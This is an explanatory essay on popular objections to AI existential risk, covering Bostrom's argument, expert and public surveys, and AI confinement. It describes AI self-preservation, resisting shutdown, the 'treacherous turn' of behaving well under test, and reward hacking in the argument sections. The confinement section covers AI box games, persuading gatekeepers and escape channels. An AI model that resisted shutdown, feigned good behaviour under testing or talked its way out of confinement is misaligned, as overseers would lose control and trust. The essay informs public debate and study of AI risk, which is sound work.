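# Popular objections to AI risk and how they have fared since 2014

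## The argument that the objections answer

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future. The worry is mostly about what researchers call a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. If one acted on aims that its makers did not intend, people might no longer be able to correct it.

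Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine cleverer than any human could design machines cleverer than itself. Few people outside the field took much notice until 2014. Since then, people have answered the warnings with the same short objections: the machine can be kept offline, it can be switched off, it has no body, it wants nothing, or the whole thing is hype. Most of these objections deny one part of a longer argument, usually without stating the rest.

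### How the argument reached the public

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain in July 2014. It reached American shops that September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). The summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), compares people with gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles than people, but people have cleverer brains, so the gorillas' future now depends on human decisions. If a machine had a better brain than ours, our future would depend on its decisions in the same way.

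Motherboard's *Superintelligence and fear mongering* called the book a "surprise best-seller". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Thousands of users shared the message, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Pasick (2014), *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also reproduced a gloomier post from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported that by October Musk was calling on governments to regulate AI development.

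The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned about AI before the book appeared. In May 2014, he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* that creating AI could be the greatest event in human history and also the last. They knew of no physical law that would stop a machine from out-computing the brain, and they complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the danger. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's article, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also included a milder view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a fairly long time.

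### AI in 2014 and AI in 2026

No AI in use in 2014 looked like a candidate for superintelligence. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from that September, Bostrom (2014) described the AI of the day as mostly specialised: one program played chess, another ranked search results, and another transcribed speech. Some beat humans at their one task but could do nothing else. Hawking and his co-authors pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and telephone assistants such as Siri. Deep learning, the method behind most later AI, was still spreading from Google to other firms, according to Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that August. A deep learning program is a network of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. To teach it to tell cats from dogs,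 engineers show it labelled pictures instead of writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts the connections after each mistake until the network labels new pictures well.

By late 2026 the leading AI systems are general-purpose and can take actions. Most are built around a large language model, a deep learning network that developers first train to predict what comes next in a text. This stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people solve problems. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further.

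Much of the further training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something gives it a score, called the "reward", and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may come from the preferences of human raters or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the result is correct. The algorithm works the same way whatever the score measures. If the model can raise its score in a way the designers did not intend, training may make it more likely to do so, and researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

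An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. A language model outputs text, and the software around it, called scaffolding, treats certain pieces of that text as commands, such as opening a page, running a program or paying an invoice. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. An agent told to fix a fault in a website will search the code, change a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again, possibly hundreds of times, without a person approving each step.

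These tasks have grown long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR researcher, the best agent measured at the start of 2026 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly five hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revisits earlier data in which that length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, five hours in January would become about fifteen by December. The margins of error are wide, since METR had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the others. But a program that can do about two days of a programmer's work is very different from a chess computer, and over a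 billion people now use conversational AI every week.

### The argument in steps

Reduced to a skeleton, the argument that Bostrom, Hawking and Musk brought to the public runs as follows.

1. People may build AI systems that far exceed human abilities.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from the goals of the people who built it and live alongside it.
3. Whatever its goal, the system will probably have reason to stay in operation and to gain resources.
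4. A system that capable could prevail over human attempts to correct it or stop it.
5. So building one carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe.

The steps restate, in plainer words, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. For the first step, Bostrom relies on there being several technical routes to superintelligence and on feedback, since an AI that is good at designing AI can help design its successor. He did not predict when superintelligence would arrive. Asked in the 2014 interview how long we had, he answered "Nobody knows" and cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century.

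The second step depends on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) had set out in *The Superintelligent Will* two years before the book. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is whatever the system pursues for its own sake. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which heads for whichever address its passenger enters. No improvement in its driving will cause it to refuse house numbers divisible by 17. The thesis concerns what is possible, and does not establish how likely a particular machine is to have a bad goal. Bostrom did think that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than anything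 resembling human values. Researchers now call a system misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers or users did not intend.

Instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the third step, is that the same means serve very different final goals. A footnote in Bostrom's paper gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but people with entirely different plans do so because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly any plan. Bostrom argues that a machine with a goal that reaches into the future would likewise have a reason to stay in operation, even without any fear of death, because it can usually do more for the goal while it is running. He reasons the same way about keeping the goal unaltered, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

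Bostrom's stock illustration is a machine that exists to make paperclips. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and a reason to take over any matter it could turn into more of them. Even a modest target may not prevent this. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep spending resources on checking the count, as long as this didn't use up anything it valued. Bostrom adds that an agent with no easy way to expand, or with rivals as strong as itself, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. Critics such as the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun reject the thesis more broadly and expect no self-preservation in machines unless people build it in.

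The fourth step is about power. Bostrom argues that a system that plans better than its overseers can foresee their countermeasures, and that testing it beforehand may not help. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, describes researchers who study a promising AI in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. The AI behaves better the more intelligent they make it, so they let it out. But a system with bad aims would also behave well while it was too weak to get away with anything else. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". This possibility makes test results hard to interpret, because both a safe system and an unsafe one waiting to act could produce a clean record.

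Versions of the argument differ in how strong their conclusion is. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, took Bostrom to argue that the default outcome of developing superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic. The Karlsruhe map uses the weaker word "plausible", which makes its conclusion harder to refute. If a sceptic gives each of the first four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. These odds are only illustrative, but most people would call a 6% chance of extinction a serious risk. To rule out a serious risk by disputing these steps, the sceptic has to show that at least one is very improbable, because moderate doubt about each of them may not be enough.

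### Where each objection enters

| Objection | Step | What the objector denies |
|---|---|---|
| "It is exaggerated" | 1 | That AI is, or soon will be, as capable as the argument requires |
| "It has no desires of its own" | 2 and 3 | That a machine has goals which could conflict with ours, or any reason to preserve itself |
| "Switch it off" | 3 and 4 | That a machine would resist, or that resistance would succeed |
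| "Keep it off the internet" | 4 | That a machine without a connection could affect the outside world |
| "It has no body" | 4 | That software could do physical harm or hold physical power |
| "The warnings are marketing or a distraction" | None | That the people giving the warnings are sincere, or that the subject deserves the attention |

"Switch it off" has two entries because it contains two claims. The first is that a machine would not try to prevent its shutdown, which depends on its goals. The second is that it could not succeed against determined people, which depends on its power. Either claim can be true without the other. The charge of marketing differs from the other objections because a warning can be true even if it serves the interests of the person who gives it.

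Many objections concern the fourth step because the limits they propose work on every other machine and so come to mind easily. Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a superintelligence into limits on what it can do and choices about what it is motivated to do. Cutting its connection, being ready to switch it off and not giving it a body are all limits on what it can do. He thought such limits unreliable against a superintelligence, and he was already answering questions about two of them in the September 2014 interview, which covered pulling the plug and whether to stop building robots. He replied to the question about robots that the danger lay in the machine's mind and had nothing in particular to do with its body.

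These objections are short and nontechnical, but many of the people who make them are eminent in the field. Russell wrote in 2019 that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response he met among AI researchers. He quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, who compared worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell is a party to the dispute and chose his examples in order to rebut them, so his article is poor evidence of how many researchers thought this way or how carefully they had argued it elsewhere. His examples also include a fuller argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal set by humans would have to understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell replied that the program might understand this perfectly well and have no reason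 to stop.

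## Who raises the objections and how they can be sorted

The people who dismiss existential risk from AI agree on little else, and their reasons can be nearly opposite. Some build AI, as LeCun and Ng do, and others distrust the companies that build it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects press statements from both groups. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said the problems AI already causes deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, questioned the warnings because some of the people giving them were also investing heavily in AI companies.

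Several writers have tried to catalogue the objections. Some sort them by the mistake the objector is supposedly making, and others by the step of the argument the objector rejects. The choice greatly affects how reasonable the objectors look.

### Sorting by mistake

Russell's 2019 list runs roughly from the silly to the serious. It opens with arguments he thinks hardly deserve a reply, such as the point that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Later entries include objections from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who holds that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless, and from the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with serious risks. Russell introduces them all as "various forms of denial". He suspects tribalism behind a report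 that doubted superhuman robots were possible, and by the end of the article he asks the field to stop its "tribal name-calling".

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes at length a more useful division, also Russell's. Some listeners deny that the problem is real. Some accept it but say that nobody should work on it, because it is hopeless or because something else matters more. Others offer an instant fix, such as "keep it offline" or "switch it off", which usually begins "But can't we just...?" Unlike most people who say that machines want nothing, someone who proposes an off switch has at least allowed that the machine might misbehave.

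Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compiled a much longer list, with about 35 objections under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The list works well as a checklist but is muddled as a classification, because "technical" describes what an objection is about, while "bias" describes a fault in the person raising it. "The majority of AI researchers is not worried" is listed under bias, although a survey could check it. The thirteen technical objections include the claims that an AI could be switched off and that it has no body. Confining the machine appears only as "Just box it", in a list of objections left for future work.

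Yampolskiy sorts the people who raise objections before he discusses the objections themselves. His categories include non-experts, "wrong experts" who know AI but not AI safety, people who have not read the literature, and people whose livelihoods depend on AI. He lists Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, under "professional skeptics". But Shermer had argued that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of conditions and would not happen if any one of them failed. This is the same reasoning as multiplying the probabilities of each step in Bostrom's argument, and it needs an answer regardless of Shermer's profession.

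In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with nearly the same title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) go further and sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". The headings include "Crux of Time Illusion" and "Something is Impossible Illusion", so readers learn that an objection is considered mistaken before they read it. This is unfair to some serious positions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of things going well by default at 90%, partly because AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways first and people will learn from the failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy file this under "Crux of Time Illusion" and answer that it is "not necessarily true". That is correct, but Shah had left a 10% chance that things would not go well by default.

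Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give a similarly weak answer to the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for a future general AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They reply that the safety community has published a significant number of papers. This shows that people can write about the subject in advance, but Littman doubted whether such work would be useful. They respond better when they point out that AI already operates in the world, so today's engineers have something to study.

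### Sceptics and deniers

Yampolskiy says he adapted the definition of "AI risk denial" from the language of climate change denial. He also compares AI developers' conflict of interest to that of tobacco companies, which for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He softens the comparison by calling sceptics very smart and ethical people, and by saying that "skepticism" is a fairer word than "denial" for superintelligent systems, because they don't exist yet and nobody can test them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy similarly distinguish deniers, who dismiss the danger altogether, from sceptics, who accept some of it.

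The comparison is weak because a denier has to be denying an established result. Climate scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physics. Yampolskiy's evidence of consensus consists of open letters, industry coalitions and agreement within the AI safety community, which many people join because they are already worried. An early reader of the preprint objected to this selection effect and pointed out an inconsistency. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are unconcerned, Yampolskiy replies that facts are not up for a vote, and that 2 + 2 = 5 would be wrong even if every mathematician believed it. If so, the consensus of safety researchers can't settle the matter either.

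The same reader disliked a passage that multiplies a tiny probability of superintelligence by the "infinite value of the Universe" to argue against the sceptics. With an infinite stake, the same arithmetic would justify concern about any danger someone can imagine.

Sceptics have been at least as rude. Yampolskiy's collection of their phrases includes "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse".

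Swoboda and colleagues complained instead that academics had developed the case for worry in books and papers, while the case against it appeared mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, where hardly anyone had laid it out carefully. They chose three arguments that they thought especially popular: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real problem is human frailty, and that people will have checkpoints at which to intervene. They rewrote each as numbered premises with a conclusion, then examined whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. They didn't attribute the finished versions to anyone in particular, so a critic may not recognise every premise. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so this paper also has an interested party among its authors, though readers can check the numbered premises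 for themselves.

### Sorting by the step that the sceptic rejects

The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* is a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people worried about AI. It groups sceptics by which part of the argument they reject. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence is not coming, or not for a very long time. "How-skeptics" think it could not take over, and "why-skeptics" think it would not want to. "Solvabilists" expect people to solve the problem in time. "Anthropociders" would be content to see AI replace humanity.

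This way of sorting is fairer because it assigns each sceptic a position that would defeat the whole argument if true. The post also notes that people can combine weaker versions. Someone might think that AI is somewhat far off and that the danger is fairly easy to fix, and so be unworried without being certain of either. But the scheme doesn't work well for suspicion about motives. It puts the charge that companies exaggerate the danger for publicity under "fizzlers", although that charge could be true whether or not superintelligence is coming.

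In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that studies how AI may develop, looked for gaps in the argument herself instead of collecting sceptics' objections. She reduces the case to three claims: that superhuman AI will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be very bad for people, and that such systems would then take control of the future from humans. She lists gaps in each claim and, for many of them, describes what the world would look like if the gap mattered.

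One objection concerns goals that are nearly right. Some writers on AI risk have argued that leaving out a single component of human values would ruin the result. Grace compares learning values to learning human faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image-generating programs almost never do, because they learn from many photographs. If AI systems learn human values as well as they learn faces, small errors might be tolerable, and people who trained a system to care about something would mostly get what they trained for. This objection is much less well known than most of the popular ones, but it is a more serious challenge to the argument.

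Grace wrote down what to expect for each gap, so later events can count for or against it. In one of the 2022 descriptions, customers mostly want programs such as GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Developers have since put much effort into agents, which counts against that part of the description. Grace's broader point, that a system can work towards a goal without pursuing it regardless of the consequences, does not depend on that part.

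### Premise and inference

The popular objections are much shorter than Grace's, and they fall into three groups. The first relies on a barrier around the machine, the second on something the machine lacks, and the third on a fault in the warning or the people who give it. Each objection has a factual premise and an inference, the conclusion the objector draws from it. In conversation, people usually state the premise and leave the inference to the listener.

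| Group | Objection | Premise | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine can be contained | "Keep it off the internet" | People can run a powerful AI without any connection to the outside world | So it cannot affect anything outside |
| | "Switch it off" | People can stop an AI whenever they choose | So they will stop it before it does serious damage |
| The machine lacks something | "It has no body" | An AI is software and has no limbs | So it cannot do physical harm or hold physical power |
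| | "It has no desires of its own" | A machine has no wants, fears or ambitions | So it will not act against people or resist them |
| | "It is exaggerated" | AI is not, and will not soon be, as capable as the warnings assume | So nobody needs to worry about it now |
| The warning is not to be trusted | "It is marketing" | Companies gain when their products sound dangerously powerful | So the danger is not real |
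| | "It is a distraction" | Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms | So people should set the subject aside |

Evidence can bear differently on an objection's premise and on the inference drawn from it. Yampolskiy answers the "switch it off" objection by pointing to computer viruses. Applied to viruses, the premise is that people can switch off an infected computer, and the inference is that viruses therefore cannot do serious damage. The premise is true, since infected computers have working power switches. The inference fails because viruses have done serious damage anyway, when owners didn't notice the infection, needed the machine, or switched it off after the virus had spread. A virus that kept a computer running whatever its owner did would refute the premise. If owners had noticed every outbreak and unplugged their machines in time, the evidence would support both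 the premise and the inference.

Sorting the objections this way doesn't settle whether people could switch off an advanced AI, but it does explain why arguments about these objections so often go nowhere. One side defends the premise while the other attacks the inference. For example, a sceptic may show that a language model has no body without showing that it needs one to do harm. If a critic replies by showing that a model can do harm without a body, that still doesn't establish that it will.

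An objection's premise often describes today's AI, which people can test, while its inference covers systems that nobody has built. An experiment can therefore settle the premise but only provide limited evidence about the inference. An inference can also fail to show that a catastrophe is impossible but still show that it is less likely. Cutting a machine's connection, for example, may make a catastrophe much less likely without ruling it out, in which case it is worth doing as a precaution but is not enough reason to stop worrying. Even completely refuting an objection would restore only one step of the argument for existential risk, and the other steps would still need their own support.

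### What AI experts believe

The best evidence on why experts disagree about AI risk began with interviews that the researcher Vael Gates conducted with around 100 AI experts in March 2022. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, later analyzed 42 of the interviews, in which the experts responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and turned the leading ones into nine survey statements. The statements cover the off switch, machines without goals and exaggerated risk. None of them mentions the internet, bodies or marketing, which is fairly weak evidence that those objections were less prominent among the researchers Gates interviewed.

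Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the average score in three groups, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

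| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
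| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Each of the four sceptical statements has sizeable support, but none has a majority. The off-switch objection has the least, although Russell thought it was perhaps the most common reply among AI researchers. Both may be right, since the first objection someone raises in an argument may not be the one they would endorse in a survey.

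The figures also show that some people who think catastrophic risks are overstated still think researchers should be concerned about them. Since 43% hold the first view and 77% hold the second, at least 20% must hold both.

The column for safety researchers needs caution because it is probably based on seven people's answers. Every average in it is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, 4.71 is 33/7). Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through the fellowship programme that supported Field's work. The low response rate could bias every column, because people with strong views either way may have been more willing to answer.

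The sceptical beliefs tended to go together. Respondents who thought that people can always turn AI off were also more likely to think of it as a tool without goals and to call the risks overstated. Field describes two world views, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". The objections are logically separate, so one can be wrong even if another is right. But someone who holds them together may give up one and feel no more worried than before.

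Field attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity, which fits Yampolskiy's complaint about "wrong experts". Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which understates the figure in its own table.) Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

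In this sample, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was a modest −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Cause could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, the best-known example of instrumental convergence, although most of them were unfamiliar with the phrase. 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard textbook name for fitting a model to its training data.

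Field also ran an experiment that helps test whether people are sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt by Russell on the dangers, two other warnings, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions then moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish an effect. If unfamiliarity explained their scepticism, reading an argument should have changed more minds. However, a five-minute reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

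Much larger surveys of AI researchers exist, but they mostly ask for forecasts. In the AI Impacts survey, which Field cites, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. This result shows how many experts see a serious risk, but it shows very little about why the others don't.

### What the public believes

Polls of the public rarely ask for reasons either. An exception is *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023), which reports a British poll of 2,003 adults from March 2023. Among people with an opinion, about half put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction within a hundred years below 1 in 100. When asked why, only 12% of this group said that advanced AI would not arrive in that time, while 61% said that other things were more likely to destroy civilisation. Public First, the firm behind the poll, also surveyed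 2,052 Americans that month and found a similar pattern, with 9% and 53% giving those reasons.

The LessWrong taxonomy, apparently drawing on the British poll, adds two figures that are closer to the popular objections. Of the doubters, 34% did not believe that AI would be able to defeat humanity, and 35% did not believe that it would want to. Each group is roughly one in seven of all British adults. The taxonomy also wrongly describes the 61% as believing that civilisation will be destroyed before AI could do it. They had only said that other causes were more likely, and someone can think nuclear war is more likely than AI to destroy civilisation without expecting either to do so.

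Few people believe that an AI could never be as smart as a human. In the British poll 13% said so, and in the American one 12% did. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up American poll, taken a year later, in which 55% expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. Only 23% thought that trying to build a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% had not known that leading laboratories were trying. So the public seems less doubtful that very capable AI is coming than that it would be what kills us.

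The British poll may also help explain why the objection "it has no desires" appeals to people. Asked what it would take for a machine to match human intelligence, respondents most often chose feeling emotions (49%). Someone who ties intelligence to emotion may take "it feels nothing" as a reason to doubt the machine's abilities as well as its motives.

By 2026 pollsters were asking mostly about the pace of AI and what the government should do. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% thought so, while 2% said too slowly. In late September an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten also wanted the government to make keeping AI under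 human control a priority. That answer doesn't show whether respondents believe people can always turn AI off, because someone who is sure they can and someone who is terrified that they can't could both give it.

Belief in the danger does not always make it a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but just 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, interprets this as indifference, but a voter can care a good deal about an issue without ranking it in the top two. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so most of those who ranked AI that high must have done so for other reasons.

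All of these polls come from Britain and the United States. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, cautions that attitudes can differ a lot between regions.

Pollsters seem never to have asked specifically about three of the popular objections: that people can keep AI off the internet, that it has no body, and that the warnings are marketing. People very rarely mention the missing body when they explain in their own words why they reject the risk. Polls cover the distraction objection only slightly better, because asking whether other dangers are greater does not show whether people think talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how many people hold these views, or whether the number has changed since 2014.

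## "Keep it off the internet"

A computer with no connection to any other machine cannot send an email, move money or copy its files elsewhere. Armed forces and nuclear plants protect some of their most sensitive computers this way. People who worry about what an AI might do could run it on a computer like that. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI or give it good goals first. It is also possible with some AI today. Anyone can download one of the smaller free language models and use it on a laptop with the wireless connection turned off.

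"Keep it off the internet" can mean at least three arrangements, which differ a lot in strength. An air gap means that a computer has no network connection to the outside world, so anything going in or out has to travel on a disk, on paper or in somebody's head. A filtered connection puts the computer on a network but uses software to let only some traffic through, such as requests to approved websites. A question-answering machine, which researchers call an oracle, answers questions but can take no other action. An oracle could run behind an air gap or on a public website.

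People who argue about this objection often have different arrangements in mind. A critic who points out that hackers regularly get through filters has given no reason to doubt an air gap, but someone who defends the air gap may be defending an arrangement that hardly anyone uses for AI.

### The early debate

The idea of confining an AI is much older than Bostrom's book. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought that, given a few years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. A year for the prisoner would last about half a minute for the captors. The prisoner would have plenty of time to plan, but speed alone wouldn't be enough to escape, because the captors can read only a few sentences in half a minute and would still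 have to act on the advice.

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, began playing a game to test whether people would keep an AI confined. He played the AI, and the other player was a gatekeeper who had said that no argument could persuade them to let it out. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky could not bribe them with real money or favours. Both of the 2002 gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars, won one, lost two and stopped.

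The AI box games became famous among people worried about AI, but they are weak evidence. Yudkowsky's three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real AI or only on someone playing a game. Yudkowsky did worse once more money was at stake, which may mean that the stakes matter. But a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games show little more than that some people who are sure they can't be persuaded are wrong.

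In a 2010 paper on superintelligence, the philosopher David Chalmers considered building an AI inside a simulated world and letting no information pass between that world and ours. Such a "leakproof" system would be safe but pointless, because nobody could observe what happened inside it. Observing it would let information out, and what people learned might change what they did.

Bostrom divided confinement along similar lines in *Superintelligence*. Physical confinement stops the machine from affecting the world except through approved channels, and he suggested adding a metal mesh to block radio signals. Informational confinement limits what may pass through those channels. He thought the people reading the output were a weak point, since a clever enough machine might persuade them. He also described an experiment, published in 2002, in which a program searched by trial and error for a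 circuit that would produce a regular electrical pulse. One of the circuits it found instead worked as a radio receiver and picked up the signal from nearby computers. The program had no knowledge of radio, but its search still found a channel the experimenters had not thought of. However, the circuit only received a signal, which is far from controlling anything outside.

All these writers had noticed the same difficulty: an AI is useful because of its output. Suppose an oracle is asked to design a drug. If chemists can fully check the design, they lose little by confining the machine. If they can't, they must either discard the design or trust it, and if they trust it, they carry out the machine's plan for it. People can reduce the danger by restricting the output. A machine that may only answer yes or no gives out one bit per answer. Twenty answers are enough to pick one option from about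 a million that people have drawn up, but the machine could not practically write a program or explain a disease.

The difficulty is smaller for some tasks. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so people need not trust whoever produced it, and a confined machine that only proved theorems might be useful and fairly safe. Bostrom also suggested asking several differently built oracles the same question and showing people only the answers on which the oracles agreed. This should catch errors and schemes unless all the machines share them.

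The critics of confinement mostly objected to the conclusion that it left nothing to worry about, rather than to confinement itself. Bostrom and two colleagues concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Russell supported confinement more strongly in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle without internet access rather than a general-purpose agent.

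### How developers connected their models

The early debate assumed that builders would start with a sealed machine and then decide whether to let it out. Language models developed in almost the reverse way. Developers trained the early ones on a stored copy of text from the web, and the finished models could not look anything up. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could not open web pages, and its knowledge stopped in 2021. It was in effect an oracle on a public website, where anyone could ask it a question and act on the answer.

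In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a research model that could search the web and follow links. The company acknowledged that browsing could have side effects and that the risk would grow with capability, but judged that the model was far from capable enough to exploit them dangerously. It therefore relied for safety on the model's limited abilities rather than on restricting its access.

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March, nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services to search for flights, order groceries or send messages at work. It also announced a browsing tool that could fetch web pages but not fill in forms. OpenAI said this restriction reduced some risks without eliminating them.

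The filters then loosened. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that let its Claude models operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used its own browser to fill in forms and place orders on websites. That year, both companies also sold programming agents that read and changed customers' code, and a common standard made it easy to connect a model to a firm's documents and databases. Models that can search the web are now an ordinary consumer product.

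Max Tegmark, who had signed the 2014 warning with Hawking, complained in *Time* in April 2023 that there had once been an informal list of things not to do with powerful AI, including connecting it to the internet and teaching it to write code, and that the industry had broken every rule on it. No leading developer had announced a plan to keep its best models offline. Doing so would have made little commercial sense, because customers pay for services that need a connection, such as agents that book flights.

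Someone could reply that the objection was only ever about dangerous systems, which people would keep offline. This is more reasonable, and companies do take this precaution. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models can break into computers run without an internet connection. But developers have to know which systems are dangerous before they connect them. They run the tests because they don't yet know what a new model can do, so the tests themselves need the strongest isolation. In 2026 that isolation failed at several organisations.

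### OpenAI and Hugging Face

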